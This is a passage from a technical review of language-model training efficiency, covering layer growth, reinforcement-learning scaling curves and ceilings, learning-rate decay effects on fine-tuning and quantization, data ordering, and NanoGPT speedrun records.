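The older and more common kind of dropout switches off individual signals inside layers and saves hardly any compute. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) found that this kind of dropout harms models that see each text only once, according to Elhoushi and colleagues. That doesn't contradict the results for skipping whole layers, which helps mainly by reducing the compute per update.

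### Making the layers wider

Growing a model's width means enlarging the weight matrices inside each layer. Earlier work mostly did this within the first 10 to 30% of training, when it saves little compute. For example, training at half size for the first 20% of a run saves 10% of the compute. Growing later saves more but tends to destabilize training. *SPARKLING* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) identified two causes of this instability.

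Widening a model can change the size of the signals passing between its layers. Each output of a weight matrix is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the trainer doubles the number of inputs by copying both the inputs and their weights, every sum doubles, so the trainer has to halve the weights. If the new weights are random, the sum's variance doubles instead, so the weights should be multiplied by 1/√2. In tests on a mixture-of-experts model that grew after 100 billion of its 200 billion training tokens, this rescaling often caused a larger jump in loss at first but always led to a lower final loss.

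The other cause is symmetry. Identical copies receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the extra width adds nothing. Yu and colleagues break the symmetry by clearing the optimizer's record of past gradients for the new weights and giving those weights their own learning-rate warmup.

They report savings of up to 35% when the width doubles. By the formula above, training at half the size for half the run would save only 25%, so the rest must come from the grown model reaching the target loss early or from growing at a different time. Either way, doubling the width can't save as much as growing from almost nothing to 60 layers.

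### Whether to count the small model

Some studies of progressive training compare only the grown model with a large model trained from scratch, leaving out the compute used before growth. Bu points out that savings reported this way have to be discounted. Suppose a model trains at half size for half the run, then doubles in size and matches the loss of a full-size run of the same length. It has used 75% of the full-size run's compute, a 1.33-fold saving. Counting only the second half gives 50%, a 2-fold saving. Leaving out the earlier compute matters much less when the starting model is very small. If the starting model is 2% of the full size and grows 80% of the way through the run, the saving is 4.6-fold with the earlier compute included and 5-fold without it.

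Ignoring the compute used to train the small model can be reasonable if that model already exists. Suppose a laboratory has a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. It doubles the model's size and trains it on another 500 billion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10²² more. If a 14-billion-parameter model trained from scratch would need 800 billion tokens, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, to reach the same loss, reusing the old model reduces the laboratory's new compute by 37%. A laboratory that had to train both stages would use 25% more compute than it would by training from scratch.

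The first laboratory has put its earlier compute to good use. But the full recipe uses more compute than ordinary training, so it does not improve the trade-off between compute and performance. If the 7-billion-parameter model was also useful in its own right, it would be fair to count only part of its training compute toward the larger model.

The advantage of starting from a finished checkpoint can also disappear as training continues. A common way to reuse a checkpoint is to turn it into a mixture-of-experts model by copying parts of each layer into several experts. According to Bu, several studies have found that after a few hundred billion tokens, such models fall behind ones trained from scratch. For a long enough run, starting from the checkpoint may therefore be worse than training from scratch, even without counting the compute used to train the checkpoint.

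## Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, laboratories use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. Researchers usually measure progress by the share of correct answers, which tends to level off at a ceiling well below 100%. Some training choices mainly change how quickly a run approaches this ceiling, while others seem to change its height. The choice that looks best in a short run may therefore be wrong for a long one. The best-supported examples are large batches and long responses, which slow early progress but lead to a higher estimated ceiling. However, most of these ceilings are extrapolations, and the best-known forecasts started from a point where the run had already made about 90% of its total gain.

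### Learning from checked answers

For each update, the model writes several answers to every problem in the batch, and a program marks them right or wrong. The update makes tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and tokens in worse-than-average answers less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem, four are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.75, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This method is the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and many later recipes.

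*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the compute into generating answers, updating the weights and, if another model does the scoring, computing rewards. By the rule from pretraining, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes another 6N, so generation should account for roughly a quarter of the FLOP. It takes a much larger share of the hardware, because generating tokens one at a time leaves much of each chip's capacity idle. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) assigned 64 of the 80 GPUs in a typical run to generation. They measured compute in GPU-hours, which, unlike FLOP, include this idle capacity.

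### A curve with a ceiling

A pass rate can't exceed 1, and it usually stops rising earlier because some problems remain too hard for a given model. Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate after compute C as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the asymptote. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Rearranging the formula makes B easier to interpret:

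(R − R₀)/(A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B.

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. Doubling the compute doubles this ratio if B is 1 and quadruples it if B is 2. Going from half of the total gain to 90% of it raises the ratio from 1 to 9, which takes nine times as much compute if B is 1 and three times as much if B is 2.

Far above C_mid, the curve approaches A minus a power of compute. This is the same form as a power-law frontier in pretraining, with A in place of the irreducible loss. But a pretraining frontier joins the final results of many runs, while this curve follows one model through a single run on a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warmup, so their checkpoints don't have the problem of an unfinished cosine run. Their experiments don't show whether a cooldown would raise the pass rate, so the constant learning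 rate may account for part of the measured ceiling.

Suppose two recipes both start at R₀ = 0.2. Recipe 1 has A = 0.55, B = 1.5 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours, and recipe 2 has A = 0.65, B = 1 and C_mid = 3,000.

| GPU-hours | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 3,000 | 0.494 | 0.425 |
| 9,000 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| 16,000 | 0.545 | 0.579 |
| 100,000 | 0.550 | 0.637 |

Recipe 1 has the higher pass rate until 9,000 GPU-hours, so a laboratory with only 5,000 should choose it despite its lower ceiling. Recipe 1 needs 1.7 times as much compute as recipe 2 to reach a pass rate of 0.545, and 4.8 times as much to reach 0.549. It never reaches 0.55, which recipe 2 reaches after 10,500 GPU-hours.

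### Speed and ceiling in ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such comparisons, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They set aside 1,000 of the roughly 53,000 problems and measured the pass rate on these every 100 updates, sampling 16 answers per problem. They first tested choices one at a time in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, some of which they extended. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Their largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, as much as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

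Three repeats of ScaleRL gave asymptotes that varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise. By this standard, four kinds of choice mainly affected speed:

- The data curriculum permanently drops a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.
- Loss aggregation determines whether every answer, every problem or every token counts equally.
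- Normalization divides the advantages by their typical size, either within one problem's answers or across the batch.
- The asynchronous pipeline sends new weights to the generating GPUs as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of an answer, so that fewer GPUs wait. Part of this gain is a saving in GPU-hours rather than in FLOP.

The curriculum and the pipeline also raised the fitted ceiling somewhat when tested alone, but reverting them in the full recipe changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error.

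The type of loss and the numerical precision had larger effects in the early tests. The weights that generate an answer differ slightly from the weights under training, and the loss corrects for this with the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. DAPO, a common variant of GRPO, ignores a token when its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. CISPO, the loss in ScaleRL, caps the ratio but still learns from the token, and it reached a much higher ceiling. The generation and training software also compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Using 32-bit numbers in the output layer reduced these differences and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

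In the full recipe, however, undoing either choice hardly changed the ceiling. Going back to DAPO lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, so the run was slower but heading for about the same pass rate. Khatri and colleagues think the choices make up for one another's weaknesses, and they found that the extra precision still helped a larger model. Another possible explanation is that the early runs were too short to determine their ceilings well.

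The evidence on batch size and response length comes from the complete recipe. These are the fitted values:

| Answers per update | Response limit, tokens | C_mid, GPU-hours | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 14,000 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| 768 | 14,000 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 2,048 | 14,000 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| 768 | 32,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |

The largest batch and the longer limit each raise the asymptote A by 0.035 and more than quadruple C_mid. Where the curves cross depends on the starting pass rate. For starting rates between 0.2 and 0.4, the largest batch overtakes the standard one at 30,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, and the longer limit overtakes the shorter one at 28,000 to 40,000. These crossing points are very sensitive to errors in A. At a starting rate of 0.2, lowering A for the largest batch from 0.645 to 0.625 moves the crossing from 45,000 GPU-hours to about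 74,000.

Changing the model raised the fitted asymptote more than changing either setting did. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, had a fitted asymptote of 0.710 and outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found a similar trade-off in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models. With 32 problems per batch, runs with few answers per problem improved quickly and levelled off early, while runs with more answers kept improving for longer. The best number of answers grew with the compute budget, then stopped growing. In their main test, 512 answers per problem did better than larger numbers, up to 2,048. Khatri and colleagues saw little effect from the number of answers per problem, but they kept the total batch at 768 answers, so more answers per problem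 meant fewer problems.

The results suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, much as the growth of the critical batch size during training suggests for pretraining. Neither study tested this, because every run kept its settings fixed.

### Lengthening the responses in stages

Developers have scheduled the limit on response length more often than any other setting. A short limit reduces the compute needed to generate each answer, but the model gets no reward for an answer that the limit cuts off. In February 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a limit that rose from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens. They started from a model already trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Their training raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 28.8% to 43.1%, and took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours,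 or about $4,500.

According to the model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the first training stage lasted 1,040 updates and used 8 GPUs, while the later stages used 32. The second stage ended at update 1,520. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, the card of a later model, reports accuracies of 33%, 38% and 43% after the three stages.

Luo, Tan and colleagues describe DeepScaleR's training as an 18-fold saving in compute, but they compare it with an estimated 70,000 GPU-hours for 8,000 updates at a limit of at least 32,000 tokens. DeepScaleR made only about 1,750 updates, which accounts for a factor of about 4.6. The remaining factor of about 4 comes from using fewer GPU-hours per update. Nobody ran the longer version, so its final accuracy is unknown.

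*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled comparison of two training runs with a 7-billion-parameter model. One run had a limit of 16,000 tokens throughout, and the other had a limit of 8,000 for the first 540 updates and 16,000 after that. Both levelled off at about 60% on AIME 2024. The staged run caught up within roughly 500 updates of the switch and saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 updates. As in progressive training, starting with the lower limit is worthwhile only if the run has time to catch up.

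The expected reward is the probability that an answer finishes within the token limit multiplied by the accuracy of the finished answers. In another run from the same report, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, about 40% of the answers were too long at the start. Over the first 100 updates, the reward rose mainly because more answers finished, while the accuracy of the finished answers fell sharply. By the end of the stage, the model's answers had shortened from 12,500 tokens to about 5,400, and its accuracy with a limit of 32,000 tokens was about the same as before.

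He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, dispute the need for stages. They trained DeepScaleR's starting model with a single limit of 16,000 tokens and a constant learning rate. After 4,380 updates, it averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks. ProRL-V2, a nine-stage recipe that they estimate used about twice as many tokens, averaged 53.1%. DeepScaleR averaged 44.9% on the same tests, but JustRL used roughly 11,500 GPU-hours (32 GPUs for about 15 days), about three times DeepScaleR's total on similar chips.

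This is good evidence that a simple recipe can do as well as a complicated one. It doesn't show that stages are useless, because the recipes differ in many other ways and He, Qu and colleagues did not test a staged version of theirs. Adding stages would probably have saved them little compute. Their model's answers shrank from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 within 1,000 updates, so the 16,000-token limit added little compute for most of the run.

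Other experiments differ on the best order and length of stages. *FastCuRL* (2025) alternates between longer and shorter limits, and a late stage at 16,000 tokens did better than one at 24,000. *SIRI* (2025) also alternates, on the theory that each short stage removes repetitive reasoning that the long stages add. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) raises the input limit from 16,000 to 24,000 tokens while keeping the output limit the same. In preliminary tests, starting at 24,000 gave worse final performance. If that result holds up, stages can sometimes affect a run's final performance as well as how quickly it trains.

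### Estimating a ceiling before the run reaches it

Early in a run, when C is far below C_mid, the formula reduces to

R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B.

A and C_mid then appear only in the combination (A − R₀)/C_mid^B, so a high A with a large C_mid can fit the data as well as a low A with a small C_mid. For example, a recipe could have the same R₀ and B as recipe 2 from the earlier example, but A = 0.80 and C_mid = 4,000. At 1,000 GPU-hours, recipe 2 has a pass rate of 0.313 and this recipe has 0.320, a difference that would be hard to detect in a noisy run. At 100,000 GPU-hours, recipe 2 has 0.637 and this recipe has 0.777.

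The successful ScaleRL forecasts were made much later in training. For the 100,000-hour run, the fitting data ended at 50,000 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curve, the run had by then made 93% of the gain to its ceiling, and it reached 98% by the end. If its pass rate started between 0.2 and 0.4, the second half of the run added only 0.01 to 0.02. Standard ScaleRL had made 90% of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. These forecasts show that the runs stayed stable and followed the curve, but they hardly test whether a fit to the lower half of the curve can predict the ceiling.

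The choice of formula mattered even that late. A power law with a free asymptote, fitted to the same half of the largest run, gave a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 without the first 5,000 GPU-hours. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 with or without those hours, close to where the run levelled off.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) fitted the error rate as a power of compute, with no performance ceiling below 100%. The fits covered Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and explained more than 99% of the variation. This need not contradict Khatri and colleagues, because the paper describes the constant slope as a feature of the phase in which performance rises quickly, and data from that phase are a poor guide to where the rise will end.

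*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the S-shaped curve with one in which the score rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles. It fits both curves to the first 200 updates of a 14-billion-parameter model and tests them on training up to update 350, nearly twice the compute. Within the fitted range, the two curves were often almost identical. Beyond it, a run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the constant-gain curve, which has no ceiling, while a run trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

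Other recent work finds the same difficulty. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) could fit ceilings only for its smallest models, with 20 million parameters, and estimated that larger ones would need about ten times as much compute per run. Among ten of the small models, ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), curves with and without a ceiling fitted about equally well for a model at 57% of its estimated ceiling.

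Estimates of a run's performance ceiling can be fairly stable once the run is well advanced. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the formula of Khatri and colleagues to the cumulative share of problems solved, and the fits stayed stable when the researchers removed up to 30% of the data from the end of the run. They still warn that the true asymptote is unknown. An unstable run may have no useful fit. For such runs, *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the best performance before any collapse as the ceiling.

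Forecasts over much larger increases in compute have worked in computer games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, predicted performance in two game environments at up to 100 times the compute used for fitting. They measured performance with a variant of Elo ratings, which have no fixed maximum, instead of the average score. Their agents were not language models, so the result may not apply to pass rates on a fixed set of problems.

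### Held-out problems and new tasks

ScaleRL's performance ceilings were measured on problems held out from the training collection. Khatri and colleagues chose such problems because they give smooth, predictable curves. Performance on other tests mostly improved along with the pass rate on held-out problems, but with smaller batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early while that pass rate was still rising.

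The gap is wider between subjects. Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics and saw steady gains on other mathematics tests, very little change in coding and science, and, for the larger models, worse results on logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. The same mathematics training also had opposite effects on a Qwen model and a Gemma model on many other tasks. A fitted ceiling is therefore specific to the model, training problems and test used.

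The measured gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the number of attempts allowed per problem. In most tests by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, especially in mathematics, training raised the success rate of single answers but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the single-answer success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

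Part of the gain from reinforcement learning under a token limit comes from models finishing their answers within the limit. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, on physics and mathematics. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often the models finished accounted for 82% of the change in score. Yang then gave the original models up to 64,000 tokens on problems where the trained models had done better at 4,000. The original models' success rate on these problems rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68% at 4,000 tokens.

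When the original models had enough tokens to finish their answers, most of the gain came from more often solving problems they could already sometimes solve. Problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. A staged schedule should therefore be judged at the token limit users will have. Under a short limit, much of its apparent gain may be improvement that the original model would have shown with more tokens and no further training.

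## The schedule's effects on fine-tuning and quantization

Laboratories rarely release a model straight from pretraining, so the schedule with the lowest pretraining loss may not produce the best finished model. In several experiments, models trained with less learning-rate decay had a higher loss at the end of pretraining but performed better after fine-tuning or quantization. Where researchers compared test scores, using models of up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage was usually about one point or less. It is uncertain whether the advantage would remain after the long further training that large models now go through.

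Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of text, such as example answers to users' instructions. It can cause forgetting, a loss of abilities learned in pretraining. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. Both change the pretrained weights.

### Why decay may make a model easier to damage

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, estimate the damage from a small change Δ to the weights. Near the end of pretraining the gradient is small, so the pretraining loss rises by about

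½|Δ|²κ,

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the change. Researchers call this curvature sharpness. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.40 and κ = 4, and another has a loss of 2.43 and κ = 2. If both move a distance of 0.1, the sharper model is still ahead, at 2.42 against 2.44. If they move 0.2, it falls behind, at 2.48 against 2.47.

The learning rate limits how sharp a model can become. On the parabola ½kx² from the toy model of jitter, an update without noise turns x into (1 − ηk)x. If ηk is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle in a valley whose curvature k exceeds 2/η. Lowering the rate to a tenth of its peak raises this limit tenfold. In small networks trained with plain gradient descent, sharpness often climbs to about 2/η and stays there.

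Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, caution that nobody has proved the same for language models, which have noisier gradients and different optimizers, but their measurements are consistent with it. They added random noise to the weights of saved checkpoints and measured how much the predictions changed. In two open models trained with WSD, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), this sensitivity was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply during the cooldown. SmolLM3 also began to forget more in fine-tuning at the same point. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, because they did not train a second SmolLM3 without a cooldown.

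### Shorter cooldowns and flatter models

Watts and colleagues varied the schedule in models with 20 to 150 million parameters. To test cooldown length, they trained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens using WSD with a final learning rate of 10% of the peak, and kept compute the same across runs. A cooldown over the last 20% of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss. After fine-tuning on code, however, the model with a 5% cooldown, the shortest they tried, had the best combination of low loss on code and little forgetting. For 4-bit quantization, a 10% cooldown was better than a 20% cooldown. Raising the peak learning rate also reduced forgetting, even beyond the peak that gave the lowest pretraining loss.

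They compared the models over a wide range of fine-tuning learning rates. This matters because a sharper model may only need a lower rate. Rofin and colleagues found that lower fine-tuning rates caused less forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss in four models with 1 billion parameters. A comparison at one shared rate could therefore exaggerate the harm from decay.

The largest effects came from changing the optimizer rather than the schedule. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours flat regions of the loss surface but roughly doubles the compute per update. In a comparison that matched tokens but not compute, SAM cut the 60-million-parameter model's rise in pretraining loss from 0.5 to 0.1 after fine-tuning on code.

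Using SAM only at the end takes much less extra compute. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it with SAM on a final 50 billion while the learning rate fell. This added only about 1% to the total compute. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model averaged 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for a model trained with the standard optimizer. Fine-tuning on mathematics reduced the SAM model's score by 31% less than the standard model's, and 4-bit quantization reduced it by 40% less. They measured every drop from 43.2, so the SAM model scored higher after both changes despite its lower starting score. It had no advantage after fine-tuning on music data.

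This is good evidence that a flatter model can overtake a better one at 1 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about schedules, because both runs used the same learning rates. The evidence on cooldown length comes from a tiny model trained on 3,200 tokens per parameter. The formula for the damage is also only a rough guide, because it usually predicted more forgetting than Watts and colleagues observed, especially after long pretraining or fine-tuning at a high learning rate.

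### Pretraining with no decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues tested schedules on larger models in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They compared a constant rate after warmup with WSD, linear and cosine decay to 10% of the peak or to zero. Models of the same size were trained on the same number of tokens under every schedule, so they used the same compute. They then fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions, choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each. The table compares the constant rate with the best decayed result in each category.

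| Parameters | Pretraining loss, constant | Pretraining loss, best decayed | Score after fine-tuning, constant | Score after fine-tuning, best decayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.431 | 2.360 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| 8 billion | 2.119 | 1.992 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

Based on the Chinchilla constants, the smaller constant-rate model would have needed about 1.9 times as much compute to match the decayed model's pretraining loss, yet it finished 0.3 points ahead. In another set of runs, on 2 trillion tokens, the constant-rate model led by 0.7 points. The decayed models were also two to three times as sharp.

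A simpler reason why the higher loss did so little harm is that the constant-rate models got their cooldown during fine-tuning, when the learning rate fell to zero along a cosine. Much of their extra loss was probably jitter, which this cooldown removed.

Random variation between runs could explain some of these small leads, particularly at 1 billion parameters. Every schedule also used the same peak learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴. Decay to zero works best with a higher peak, which also seems to reduce forgetting, so a decayed model with a better-tuned peak might have performed best both before and after fine-tuning.

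Yano and colleagues also added mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more carefully selected text. After pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model at a constant learning rate, they either held the rate constant in mid-training or lowered it to zero. The decayed model's loss was 0.102 lower, but after fine-tuning it averaged 42.2 on seven tests, compared with 44.7 for the constant-rate model. It's hard to call this a general advantage for the constant rate, because it comes entirely from one test, of school mathematics, on which the decayed model scored 34.5 and the constant-rate model 54.7. On the other six, the decayed model averaged half a point higher.

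### Long training or low learning rates?

More pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the training of OLMo-1B. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on science questions than the one from 2.3 trillion, despite having used 30% more compute. The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

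The later checkpoint also had a lower learning rate, so either the extra text or the decay could explain the result. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, decaying the learning rate to zero on a separate cosine schedule for each run. At the same fine-tuning learning rate, models pretrained on more tokens still forgot more.

Rofin and colleagues nevertheless blame the decay more than the amount of text. The controlled runs don't rule this out, because runs that all end at a learning rate of zero can spend very different amounts of time at low rates. A cosine schedule keeps the learning rate below a tenth of its peak for about the last 20% of a run, which is 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest run and 26 billion in the longest.

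Quantization experiments separate the two explanations better. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant rate and started cooldowns at several points, producing finished models trained on 12 to 100 billion tokens. Quantization error, the relative rise in loss when they quantized the model, jumped during every cooldown and ended at about the same level. With cosine schedules, the error grew with the number of tokens. Earlier studies had found the same growth and attributed it to the extra data. In a 70-million-parameter model, the error still increased slowly with more tokens under WSD, so the amount of text may matter too, at least in very small models.

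The pattern also appears in much larger models. SmolLM3's quantization error stayed nearly flat over about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. In OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the error grew gradually during a cosine decay and steeply during the final linear decay.

A larger quantization error doesn't necessarily make the quantized model worse, because decay also lowers the loss before quantization. However, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that in the 160-million-parameter model, averaging checkpoints from the constant-rate run gave a higher loss than the cooldowns at full precision but a lower loss at 3 bits. Rounding to 3 bits moves the weights further than rounding to 4, so a flat loss around the weights should help more at 3 bits.

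### Good data at a low learning rate

Developers often save their best text for the end of pretraining. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* describes this as a key feature of WSD. But text used during the decay has less effect on the weights because the learning rate is lower. Under linear decay to zero, ignoring the warmup, the last 10% of the text accounts for only 1% of the learning rate summed over the run.

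Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30 billion tokens per run. They ordered the text either randomly or from lowest to highest quality, as scored by a small classifier. The table shows the average score across eight benchmarks.

| Schedule | Random order | Rising quality |
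|---|---|---|
| WSD, decay to near zero | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant rate, average of the last six checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Ordering the training text raised the score by 1.0 points with a constant learning rate but lowered it by 0.2 with a decaying one. Combining ordered text, a constant rate and weight averaging beat the usual recipe by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.2 points when most of the text was of ordinary quality and a smaller, better set came at the end. It rose to more than 1.6 points when the rate was also lowered to about a third of its peak. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small low-budget model, describes using ordered text, a constant rate and averaging in its main run.

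*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a larger set of experiments, which suggests that the problem is the timing of the decay's start. It covers more than 250 runs with a standard 630-million-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The comparisons fixed the total compute and the amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout the final phase, the loss on mathematics was lower if the mathematical text came early, mixed with web text. When the rate was constant, it was better to save the mathematical text for the end and use it unmixed.

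The best schedules kept the learning rate high when the mathematics data was introduced and lowered the rate only in the last 10 to 40% of the training period that included that data. In all 19 sets of runs, these schedules beat both a constant rate and a decay that began when the data was introduced. A laboratory can therefore avoid most of the waste and still decay the learning rate.

The very end of a run may be a poor place for the best text. Bergsma and colleagues found that models trained with the learning rate decayed to zero had, once finished, their lowest loss on batches seen slightly before the final phase. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a direct test in which the same high-quality text was placed in different tenths of a run. The text helped most in the part of the run where the finished model had the lowest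 loss on its ordinary training text.

Schedules that reach similar loss can respond differently to a change in training data. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, cosine, linear and WSD reached essentially the same loss, but adding more curated text in the last 10% of training raised the benchmark score under WSD and slightly lowered it under cosine.

### Whether the effect survives long post-training

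Most developers of large models still lower the learning rate during pretraining, then train the model much further. This practice could be justified if long post-training erases any difference in sharpness but preserves the benefits of a lower pretraining loss. Its popularity is weak evidence that this happens, since a laboratory that chooses its schedule by pretraining loss wouldn't notice if another schedule gave a better model after post-training. But short fine-tuning runs can't rule it out either. In their small-model experiments, Watts and colleagues fine-tuned on at most 10 million tokens, about 0.005% of the longest pretraining run. They left preference training, which uses comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning for later work.

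SmolLM3 offers some evidence that later training can change how sensitive a pretrained model is to quantization. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the model's 3-bit quantization error after each stage. The error fell during training on longer texts, rose sharply during mid-training on reasoning, and fell again during fine-tuning and preference training. However, without a version of SmolLM3 that skipped the decay, these measurements can't show whether the original schedule still affected the error after the final stage.

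A decisive experiment would branch several models from one run at a constant learning rate. The branches would have no cooldown, a short one or a long one, and all would train on the same total number of tokens. The model should have at least 7 billion parameters, since Springer and colleagues saw no harm from longer pretraining at that size. Each branch would then go through the same long fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with separately tuned learning rates and several repeats. The researchers would measure scores, sharpness and performance after quantization along the way. If the gaps between branches closed as post-training got longer, laboratories could keep choosing schedules by pretraining loss. If the less decayed branches stayed ahead after scores had levelled off, the cooldown would be causing lasting harm.

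## Comparing training efficiency across years and laboratories

Forecasters want to know how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. Schedules are one cause, along with new architectures, optimizers and training text, and most published estimates combine several of these. When researchers changed only the schedule in small models, they gained about 2% or less, while other changes from the same years made training several times more efficient. Estimates also depend heavily on the amount of compute and the older recipe used for the comparison. Loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show faster improvement that year, but they can't be used to separate the effects of compute, text and training methods.

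### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to GPT-2's level of loss as quickly as possible on one machine with eight H100 chips. It began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since January 2025, when the time to beat was 214.2 seconds. The table shows four records that involved a schedule and one that came from newer software.

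| Change | Before, seconds | After, seconds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate falls to 10% of its peak instead of zero, with two changes to the output layer | 204 | 188.5 | 7.6% |
| Cooldown lengthened to 45% of the run, with batches aligned to the starts of documents | 173.8 | 171.8 | 1.1% |
| Batch-size schedule | 134.9 | 132.2 | 2.0% |
| Higher minimum learning rate, with a schedule for the length of passages | 90.96 | 89.76 | 1.3% |
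| Newer version of PyTorch, the underlying software library | 178 | 173.8 | 2.4% |

Only the batch-size schedule set a record without other changes, and it saved less time than the newer software. A change in how the organizers timed runs also had a larger effect than that schedule, raising one record from 176 to 179.8 seconds. Even if the schedules were entirely responsible for their four records, together they made training 1.13 times faster, compared with 5.4 times for all the records from 214.2 down to 39.9 seconds.

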